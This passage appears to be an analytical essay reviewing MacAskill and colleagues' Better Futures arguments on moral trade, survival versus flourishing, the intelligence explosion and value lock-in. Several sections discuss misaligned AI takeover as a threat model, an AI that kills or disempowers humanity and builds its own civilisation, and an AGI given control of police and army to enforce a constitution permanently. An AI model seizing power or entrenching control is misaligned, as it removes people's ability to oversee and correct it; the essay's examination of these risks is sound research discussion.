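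Adding a floor does not make the view easygoing if the view applies the limits to good and bad things separately and then adds the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that fills 10²² star systems and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, which amounts to one star system of misery. If a star system of happiness gets more than halfway to the ceiling, a star system of misery gets more than halfway to an equally distant floor, and the future can't be mostly great.

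A view that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit is probably easygoing, but it has strange implications. If galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, the future would be worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy star system could make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. However, they consider only views that can compare every pair of futures, which they acknowledge is a very substantive assumption. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who thinks that common-sense utopia and a galaxy of blissful digital minds are too different to rank.

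### How much better are the best uses of resources?

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. They consider whether near-best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as good as the other worthwhile uses that future people are likely to choose. If so, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium achieves almost nothing by comparison.

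Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't by itself show that a near-best future is unlikely. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars because it sets out to.

The evidence about likely uses is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. In MacAskill and Assadi's informal polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Human intuitions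 may be a poor guide, though, because evolution did not optimise people for happiness and other minds might be capable of much more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, but their argument requires only a much smaller gap. If value rises in proportion to resources, a future falls short of mostly great whenever its resources do less than half as much good as they could. Suppose typical uses are a third as good as the best ones. A typical future would then have about a third of the maximum value, which is neither near-worthless nor near-best, so Fussiness doesn't imply Dichotomy. Even a thousandfold gap wouldn't imply Dichotomy if different groups divided the universe.

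### How one moral error could cost most of the value

Common-sense utopia could miss most of what is possible, even though it has no obvious faults. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples is the treatment of digital minds, which may come to greatly outnumber humans. Suppose there are 1,000 of them for every human, and each could have a life as good as a human's. Society treats them as property, and their lives are only a tenth as good as they could be. They need not suffer, and may even enjoy their work. If a human life is worth 1, then the lives of one human and 1,000 digital minds are together worth 1 + (1,000 × 0.1) = 101, out of a possible 1,001. This future loses about 90% of its potential value, although every human in it is happy and free.

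Giving digital minds more rights also carries risks. If they could vote and their population grew quickly, they might soon control society. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might then think almost everything worthwhile had been lost. And if digital minds had no wellbeing, a civilisation that filled galaxies with them would have wasted those galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think many other choices could have similar effects, including how large the population should be, what makes a life go well, and who gets the resources of space. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, which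 is about 7% of the 0.48 needed to reach the top thousandth.

The model is pessimistic partly because it treats the factors as independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also make good decisions about population and space. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times the average when they are independent. Some factors may also add together rather than multiply, so that doing badly on one would not reduce the value of the others.

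### Trade between groups with different values

Even if most people never agree on the best values, those who hold them might get much of what they want by bargaining. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord discusses exchanges that leave both sides thinking the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. For example, one person might agree to recycle if another stops littering. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future.

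In one of their examples, most people want common-sense utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and get nearly everything it wanted, while leaving the utilitarians all but one of 20 billion galaxies. Superintelligent AI could help people find such deals and write contracts that nobody can break. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one person in a million.

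Trade is less promising between groups that all want as much as possible. Two such groups could create something they both value, such as beings who are blissful and wise, but even a perfect compromise would only double what each group gets. More people may come to have unlimited wants as they grow richer and satisfy their ordinary wants.

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), MacAskill and two colleagues describe a case in which people with unlimited wants could still gain a great deal by cooperating. A million people each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 0.001, no matter who owns it. If they act separately, they all choose simulations and get 1 each.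 If they all choose flourishing civilisations, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000.

However, each person would do slightly better by keeping their simulations while everyone else switched. MacAskill and his colleagues think a government with the power to tax could solve this problem, but voluntary contracts might not. Power must also be widely spread, because with fewer than 1,000 owners nobody would gain from the switch. The argument fails for people who always spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good. It also depends on people sharing a good moral goal, since they could just as easily cooperate to produce something worthless.

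Concentrated power also makes ordinary moral trade less likely to succeed. A commenter on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that a small ruling group, drawn at random, would on average contain the same share of people with good values as the whole population. But the share would vary more, and MacAskill agreed that this variation is harmful if trade lets a minority achieve a lot. Suppose people with good values could achieve half of all possible value with 1% of the power. They would be much better off keeping that 1% than accepting a one-in-ten chance of 10% and a nine-in-ten chance of none.

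### Threats

People who can bargain can also extort. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

A few such threats could do great damage. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% for good things. If good and bad count equally, the value of the future is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach different conclusions about trade for different moral views:

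| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, bad things subtracted first and not weighted heavily | Mostly-great future likely | Mostly-great future likely |
| Ceiling on value, bad things subtracted first but weighted heavily | Unlikely | Within reach through trade |
| Ceiling on value, good and bad things limited separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Within reach through trade |
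| No ceiling on value | Unlikely, unless other groups want compatible things | Unlikely, unless other groups want compatible things |

The hopeful result for views that limit the value of good and bad things separately seems to depend on threats being the only serious source of bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that misery filling a single star system could stop the future from being mostly great. In a civilisation of 10²² star systems, cruelty or neglect could easily cause that much misery.

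It may be hard to outlaw harmful threats without also banning ordinary bargaining. There is also little public research on preventing such threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worried that rival powers in space would bring war, threats and wasteful competition, and wanted the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and align it to "the good". This might remove rivals who could make threats, but it would also remove trading partners, so the outcome would depend on whether the two countries' idea of the good was correct.

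In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after further analysis, to between 5% and 10%. This estimate leaves aside futures with astronomical amounts of suffering.

An average of 5% to 10% could mean a small chance of a near-best future and almost nothing of value otherwise, which would fit Dichotomy quite well. It could also mean that people with good values usually control a small share of resources and use that share well. In that case, people today could make the future incrementally better by increasing the share or making trade safer.

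## The argument that flourishing matters as much as survival

If MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% is about right, a civilisation that survives will probably still miss most of what it could achieve. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay of the series, he argues from this that longtermists have neglected the larger of two problems. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement he wrote with the economist Phil Trammell, gives the argument in detail.

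They conclude that work on flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. They favour doing a significant amount of both, and expect that personal fit will often determine which one a person should choose.

### The SF model

MacAskill and Trammell treat the value of the future as roughly the product of two quantities, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). Surviving is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

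The scale again runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, which MacAskill and Trammell define as a future so good that a person sees only a one in 10,000 chance of a better one. An existential catastrophe is an event before 2100 that makes it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Almost all expected value therefore comes from futures where humanity survives.

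The value of those futures also depends on whether humanity survives later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the probability that it will, so this probability scales the value of every option equally and they can leave it out. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a commenter objected that surviving one century is not enough. MacAskill (2025) replied that later risks affect work on survival and work on flourishing equally. He added that efforts to reduce those risks, such as making human decisions wiser, would look more like work on flourishing. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that settling other planets might do more for long-term safety than wiser decisions would.

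In their main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point increases this to 0.081, while raising F by one point increases it to 0.088. A point of F therefore adds eight times as much value as a point of S, and in general the ratio is S/F.

They also compare what people would gain by solving each problem completely:

Shortfall in Flourishing = S(1 − F) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

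Shortfall in Surviving = F(1 − S) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

By this measure, the problem of not flourishing is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1.

The two shortfalls add up to 0.74, but the future falls short of the best by 0.92. The other 0.18 can be gained only by solving both problems, so success on one makes the other more important. If F were already 100%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 instead of 0.02.

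The two problems are equally large when S(1 − F) = F(1 − S), which simplifies to S = F. If F is 10%, the comparison changes with S as follows.

| Probability of survival (S) | Value of a point of F, in points of S | Flourishing shortfall ÷ Surviving shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 891 |
| 80% | 8 | 36 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.47 |

MacAskill and Trammell think reasonable estimates range from S = 65% and F = 50%, a ratio of 1.9, to S = 99% and F = 1%, a ratio of 9,801. They lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of about 100.

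These ratios depend heavily on what counts as surviving. Suppose that events this century settle how good the future will be, and that of the futures MacAskill and Trammell count as surviving, nine in ten are worth 1% of the best feasible future and one in ten are worth 91%. F is then still 10%. But by Ord's standard, a future that keeps only 1% of its potential value is an existential catastrophe. If we reclassify those same futures as catastrophes, S falls to 8%, F rises to 91%, and survival becomes the larger problem by a factor of more than 100.

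*The Basic Case for Better Futures* acknowledges part of this difficulty in a footnote. Some AI takeovers and coups count as failures to survive, while others only reduce F, and MacAskill and Trammell could not find a better way to divide them. They think their definition matches how people use the term "existential catastrophe" in practice. If so, the model shows that longtermists who worked only on extinction and AI takeovers that leave a worthless future left out most of the possible losses, but not that people with a broader idea of existential risk did so.

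### How likely is survival?

MacAskill cites three estimates of the risk this century. The forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction at about 4%, and a survey of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, put it at 1%. Ord's one in six, or about 16%, covers existential catastrophes of every kind. Subtracting either of the first two figures from 100% doesn't give S, because they cover only extinction.

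*Introducing Better Futures* also refers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. MacAskill gave similar estimates on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as wdmacaskill. He put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and the total risk of a near-worthless future at a little under 20%.

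Seth Herd, who works full time on alignment, thought these estimates were far too low. He argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they study alignment, and that forecasters have spent little time on it. He took MacAskill's argument to require a risk below 10%, which he thought nobody who looks at the problem in detail can defend. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill explained that his example already assumes a 20% risk. He said that if F is 10% or less, flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk is below 90%, but granted that the argument gets a lot weaker as the risk rises. Herd said he largely agreed after this clarification.

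Some evidence supports Herd's claim about expertise. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to core AI safety ideas, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field's survey as showing that exposure partly explains their disagreement. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to study it, and, as another commenter pointed out, those who reject the arguments have less reason to publicise their views. Self-selection can have a large effect. When researchers asked the audience at a public Harvard event a version of the 2023 question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

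Flourishing remains the larger problem even on some quite pessimistic estimates of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 46% from Paul Christiano and more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, although they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". If we treat Christiano's figure as the risk of a near-worthless future and keep F at 10%, flourishing is about 11 times as large a problem as survival. With Yudkowsky's figure, survival is more than twice as large a problem as flourishing.

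Herd still disagreed about F. He thought that if people solve alignment they will probably get near-optimal flourishing, and if they don't, everyone will die. Someone who puts S at 50% and F at 90% should consider survival nine times as large a problem as flourishing. F therefore matters at least as much as the risk estimates, and estimates of F depend on the arguments about convergence and trade.

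MacAskill and Trammell give two further reasons to consider survival less important, both involving other forms of life. The first is that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, a new civilisation might evolve before Earth became uninhabitable. They think this is more likely than not, which makes S higher than people usually assume.

Aliens might also settle the region humans would have settled, and MacAskill and Trammell put the chance at about even. Suppose aliens would otherwise have used half the resources humans would use. If the two civilisations would split those resources evenly and use them equally well, a quarter of the value humans create only replaces what aliens would have created. An F of 10% then falls to about 7.7%. But a misaligned AI might spread through space and displace the aliens, which would make a takeover worse than extinction. To keep this from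 distorting the comparison, MacAskill and Trammell set the zero point at a takeover by AI with no feelings and a worthless goal.

### Which worlds need saving?

People who prevent a catastrophe also gain evidence about how well run their world is. MacAskill and Trammell suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F therefore averages 10% and the risk averages 20%, as in their main example.

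Suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Most such catastrophes occur in badly run worlds, so the probability that this world is badly run is 0.19/0.20, or 95%. The expected value of F is therefore (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 19%) = 1.9%, and preventing the catastrophe was worth only about a fifth as much as it first seemed. MacAskill and Trammell don't see a similarly strong reason to think that people who raise F will be in worlds with a low S.

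A commenter called Larks objected that the features that make a world dangerous may also make it good. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has brought much of humanity's progress, but it also increases the risk from AI. A world with a single ruler might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. If we swap the values of F in the example, giving the dangerous world 19% and the safe world 1%, then F given a successful rescue is 18.1%, and saving the world would be worth almost twice as much as it first seemed.

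MacAskill agreed that competition had often worked well but doubted that this would continue after AGI. Liberal democracies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and he does not expect these strengths to distinguish good societies from bad ones in the future. If value rises in proportion to resources, a real chance that one decision-maker creates a near-best future may also be better than a guaranteed acceptable one. He said he still felt "really torn" and shared the general preference for liberalism and decentralised power.

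Another commenter, Ben West, pointed out that much of the risk depends on technical matters, such as how hard alignment is, which seem to have little to do with how well society is run. MacAskill replied that if a rescue succeeds, alignment must have been possible and nobody else was going to do what was necessary. He expects a world like that to be in a bad state. This is plausible, but the fivefold reduction comes from illustrative numbers he and Trammell chose. They call the direction of the effect debatable and mention a technical reason it might be reversed. If computers can in principle do far more with the same processing power than they do now, AI may become dangerous faster, but a civilisation that survives could also create more value.

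### Could survival be bad?

The SF model assumes that F is positive. If F were −10%, raising S from 80% to 81% would lower the future's expected value from −0.08 to −0.081.

An early commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that promoting flourishing is a safer bet than promoting survival, for two reasons. Most wild animals may have bad lives, they greatly outnumber humans, and nobody has a good plan for helping them. People might also create huge numbers of digital minds that suffer, especially if they create those minds in order to use them.

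MacAskill said that this was part of his motivation for working on flourishing, though he doesn't think wild animals matter much here. The Sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects digital minds to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in the solar system alone. West replied that specific attempts to promote flourishing can also go wrong, such as giving rights to digital minds that outnumber humans. He thought preventing extinction often seemed one of the most reliable ways to help.

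Survival can be good on average even if preventing a catastrophe is bad. Suppose F is 22% in the well-run world and −2% in the badly run one, with the same risks as before. The average is still 10%, but after a successful rescue, the expected value of F is (0.95 × −2%) + (0.05 × 22%) = −0.8%. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this is possible on some moral views, because worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of threats and extreme suffering.

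James Brobin, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, criticised the series for leaving out negative futures. He worried that some ways of improving the future, such as those that give humanity more power, could do harm in such futures. Moorhouse answered in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think them very unlikely or unimportant.

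Preventing enormous suffering counts as work on flourishing in the SF model, but MacAskill suspects that creating more good is generally the higher priority. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad things, and he notes that many people who work to prevent extreme suffering doubt that they know how. He also estimates that bad things should count for 4 to 10 times as much as equally intense good things.

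With a weight of 10, suffering that used 1% of a civilisation's resources would cancel out the good from another 10%. MacAskill expects only that much value from a surviving future, so survival could be bad if his estimate of F is a little too high. If survival were bad, the case for raising S would be weaker, but improving the futures in which humanity survives would be more urgent.

### Do people already want to survive enough?

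MacAskill and Trammell also argue that flourishing is more neglected than survival. Most people very much want to stay alive, so society will probably do more about existential risks as the danger becomes clearer. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with the value of a statistical life, which the US government uses to estimate how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. It is about $10 million, so cutting a person's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $10,000 to that person. They put the total for the United States at over $1 trillion.

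They don't expect the country to spend that much, but they think warning signs could turn some of this latent demand into spending. By contrast, few people care whether their descendants will make a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now, or how anyone will use resources beyond the solar system. Some parts of flourishing do get attention. Many people worry about autocracy, for instance, but very few work on preventing AI-assisted military coups. Overall, MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

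MacAskill goes further and says that existential risk can be high only if there is "some truly major failure of rationality". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought such a failure was normal whenever a problem requires foresight. He pointed out that people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing has killed almost everyone who survived other causes of death. MacAskill answered that people are much more determined not to die in the next ten years, and almost never do things they know have a 5% chance of killing them.

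David Mathers, another commenter, described how a catastrophe could happen even if most people behave rationally. A company that refuses to build a dangerous AI gains little safety if its competitors build one anyway, and a single overconfident company could endanger everyone. Someone who badly wanted to be the first to control superintelligence might also accept a high risk of death. Shah likewise distinguished group rationality from individual rationality.

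This is a strong objection to the idea that self-interest will keep the risk low. The $1 trillion figure is the sum of what individuals would pay, and each of them would be better off letting everyone else pay for the protection. But the objection is weaker against the claim that survival gets more attention than flourishing, since improving the far future requires people to cooperate for even less personal benefit.

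The estimate of neglectedness also depends on what counts as work on flourishing. A commenter asked why MacAskill's recommendations differed so much from ordinary work on global health and animal welfare, which also aims to make the future better. MacAskill accepts that such work probably has some good long-term effects. If it reliably improved the values of later generations, flourishing would be less neglected than he and Trammell estimate.

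### Tractability

MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case for flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. One foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile masks for a pandemic, but changing the legal rights of AI systems or the rules for space requires governments to agree. Some people would resist reforms that went against their interests. It may also be much easier to warn people about a danger they already want to avoid than to persuade them to care about something new. New fields take years to produce results, so work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

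They estimate that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which they say roughly cancels out its greater neglectedness. They put the difference in scale at about 100, so their numbers, taken literally, favour flourishing by a wide margin. The two would be equal priorities only if flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable. MacAskill says tractability is the reason he isn't confident that flourishing deserves higher priority.

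Brobin thinks MacAskill understates what his argument implies, because if Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model had hundreds of factors instead of five, F could be so small that flourishing would be astronomically more important than survival, even if progress were extremely difficult. But a larger shortfall doesn't make a percentage point easier to gain. If hundreds of things all have to go well, fixing one might add almost nothing. The ratio of shortfalls is a good guide to priorities only if people can close a similar fraction of each gap with similar effort, and nobody has shown that they can.

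The best evidence for optimism is the history of AI safety. MacAskill and Trammell were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, and donors had almost nowhere to give beyond two small institutes. Research and new organisations changed that. AI safety researchers can also practise on today's AI systems. MacAskill and Trammell see similar opportunities for work on flourishing. People must already decide what values to give AI models, and governments will soon have to settle who owns the minerals in asteroids. These decisions could set precedents for much larger ones, if the precedents last.

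## Whether anything short of preventing catastrophe lasts

Most constitutions and empires have disappeared within a few centuries, but a reform made today would have to matter for millions of years to do as much good as preventing extinction.

Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, raised this objection with MacAskill in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Extinction is permanent, and humanity's survival may be fairly stable too if it gets through a dangerous period. Changes to values and institutions are much more likely to "wash out", meaning that later events erase their effects. The main exception would be some kind of lock-in. Mogensen asked whether the case for better futures work therefore depends on lock-in happening soon.

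MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. He gave a roughly 1% to 5% chance that intelligent life from Earth passes a point of no return towards extinction this century. He expects most of today's reforms to matter indirectly. For example, an early law on the rights of digital minds might influence a later law that AI then makes permanent. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

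### Is extinction a special case?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the objection partly applies to preventing extinction too, because another species or aliens might take humanity's place. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, there is only a 25% chance that neither does. Someone who thinks we can't predict which civilisations will be better should treat them all as equally good, and therefore value preventing human extinction at about a quarter of the usual estimate.

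AI takeover is a bigger problem for this kind of sceptic. An AI that killed or disempowered everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own, so preventing a takeover mainly changes which civilisation exists. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the far future has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but rule out, for example, one about whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

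This is a good reply to people who reject all comparisons between distant civilisations. It is weaker against those who think a few comparisons are easy and most are hard. They might be confident that a galaxy full of machines without feelings would be worse than a human civilisation, but have no idea which human government would do best over a million years.

### A century of progress in a decade

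MacAskill believes lock-in could come soon because of AI. He told 80,000 Hours that recent advances had changed his mind about timing, and that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In March 2025, he and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which describes what might follow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI research effort, they multiplied two trends. Each year, running a model of a given ability cost about a tenth as much, and developers had about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models. Together these gave 25 times as much AI labour each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But once AI does as much research as all humans combined,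 which they thought likely within two decades, the total grows at nearly the AI rate.

They then estimated that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. This allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers working at the same time partly duplicating each other's work. They raised the estimate to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

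| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1.04× | 1.5× |
| Needed for a century of progress | 1.9× | 600× |
| Needed if experiments are slow | 2.5× | 10,000× |
| AI research effort, conservative case | 5× | 10 million× |
| AI research effort, aggressive case | 25× | 100 trillion× |

The AI figures cover the decade after AI matches human researchers. In the conservative case, the computing power used to train models has stopped growing by then, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. In the aggressive case, better AI leads to better AI software, which leads to better AI again. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave this feedback loop a roughly even chance.

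Drug trials and particle physics can't go 100 times faster just because more minds are thinking about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress could still average a century's worth even if medicine stood still, and that a huge AI workforce could design much better experiments. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless countries agree to slow down. Even the conservative case exceeds the requirement a thousandfold, so the exact growth rates matter less than whether AI can replace human researchers at all.

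The early-2025 evidence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is mixed on that point. On GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing, but 18 months later the best models outscored human experts. The length of the machine-learning tasks that leading models could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. But GPQA doesn't measure the ability to carry out a complex series of tasks, and the best models of the time still fell short on long problems that required creativity and trial and error.

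### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last century happening ten times as fast, with people unable to think any faster. The United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, believed that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

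One response is to concentrate on alignment and leave everything else to superintelligent AI. The argument is that the other problems won't matter if alignment fails, and that AI can solve them if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as finding new drugs, but give several reasons why others can't wait.

Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence built there. Some solutions also take a long time. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken office well before then.

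Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, but once it has won, it has little reason to give anything away. It would prefer the guarantee only if it valued the first part of its share more than the rest. A government that wanted as many galaxies as possible would be indifferent between the gamble and the guarantee.

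### How early choices could become permanent

MacAskill thinks values and institutions could stop changing, even though they have changed constantly throughout history. They could settle as a roulette ball does, moving unpredictably while the wheel spins and then stopping in one slot. Until now, rulers have lost control because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, or faced rebellions, rivals and new inventions. He thinks advanced technology could remove all of these limits.

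His main example is a constitution enforced by AGI:

1. A government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution.
3. It keeps copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that newer versions still have the same goal.

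MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could verify how the other's AI would behave. The method works only if people have solved alignment, so this kind of lock-in is a danger mainly if AI safety goes well.

Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its citizens to support it, so it would not need to watch them. Even a free society could entrench its mistakes this way, if moral progress depends on each generation growing up with somewhat different views. Individuals might make their own religious or political beliefs impossible to change.

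Fewer events would disrupt such plans. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions would no longer cause upheaval, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, even if many powers were competing.

MacAskill adopts a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which an event locks in some feature of the world if it greatly reduces the uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, a dominant America might keep changing its government for thousands of years and still lead to a different range of futures from a dominant China.

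The first step doesn't have to be permanent either. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks even the American founders might turn out to have achieved it, if the United States builds superintelligence first and AGI then enforces institutions based on their ideas.

Overall, he expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Suppose, for example, that the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 0.25. If events by 2100 move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, which is two-thirds of the original. Even if his estimate is right, people may have no reliable way to influence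 those events.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that permanent lock-in is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that it requires a power with stable values to take over everywhere, and that the only plausible route MacAskill offers is a sudden takeover by a rapidly improving AI, a scenario Hanson has long been sceptical of. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

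*Persistent Path-Dependence* partly answers him, since neither binding treaties nor easily defended star systems require a single ruler. But MacAskill still relies on very rapid AI progress to explain why one country would become dominant. The point about aliens is less damaging, because an effect that lasts a billion years is more than long enough to matter to a longtermist.

### Delaying lock-in or improving it

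If lock-in is possible, people can try to either postpone it or improve what it makes permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calls these "keeping our options open" and "steering our trajectory". One way to postpone lock-in is to pass laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Steering includes choosing better values for AI systems or writing a better constitution for a world government.

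Postponing lock-in has the advantage that people can support it without agreeing on what the best future looks like. MacAskill already preferred postponement in his 2022 book. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that people should push for open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but that removing the risk altogether is "even better".

Postponement also has risks. A country that slows its AI development might lose its lead to a less careful rival. One way to avoid this is to give a single country or project such a large lead that it can pause without being overtaken. But MacAskill warns that this also makes autocracy more likely, so an attempt to delay lock-in could help cause one of its worst forms.

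### Can anyone predictably improve the future?

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week*, a debate on whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving futures in which we survive. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that improving those futures is much harder than preventing extinction. Researchers know the most plausible sources of existential risk and have some ideas for reducing them, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes a surviving civilisation go well, or any experience of guiding one for thousands of years. Manheim thought it plausible that most interventions would help in some futures and do harm in others, and that we don't know which are more likely.

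Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied that people could build powerful AI agents whose goals are well understood and change only in predictable ways. These agents would face no serious competition and could live indefinitely, so building them would be a predictable way to shape the far future. Another commenter, Derek Shiller, argued more generally that as technology improves, people get better at designing institutions that perpetuate themselves.

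Manheim answered that giving powerful agents well-understood goals is the alignment problem, which most people consider part of preventing catastrophe. He thought that without much more progress, powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome. His answer shows that John's route depends on AI safety. But even if alignment were solved, someone would still have to choose the agents' goals, and different choices could lead to very different futures.

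John also argued that anyone who thinks preventing extinction is valuable must have some idea of what survivors will do, and that we might be able to change some of it. Manheim replied that people can have good reasons to prevent extinction without caring about the very far future. That is true, but John's argument still applies to longtermists who prioritize preventing extinction because of the far future.

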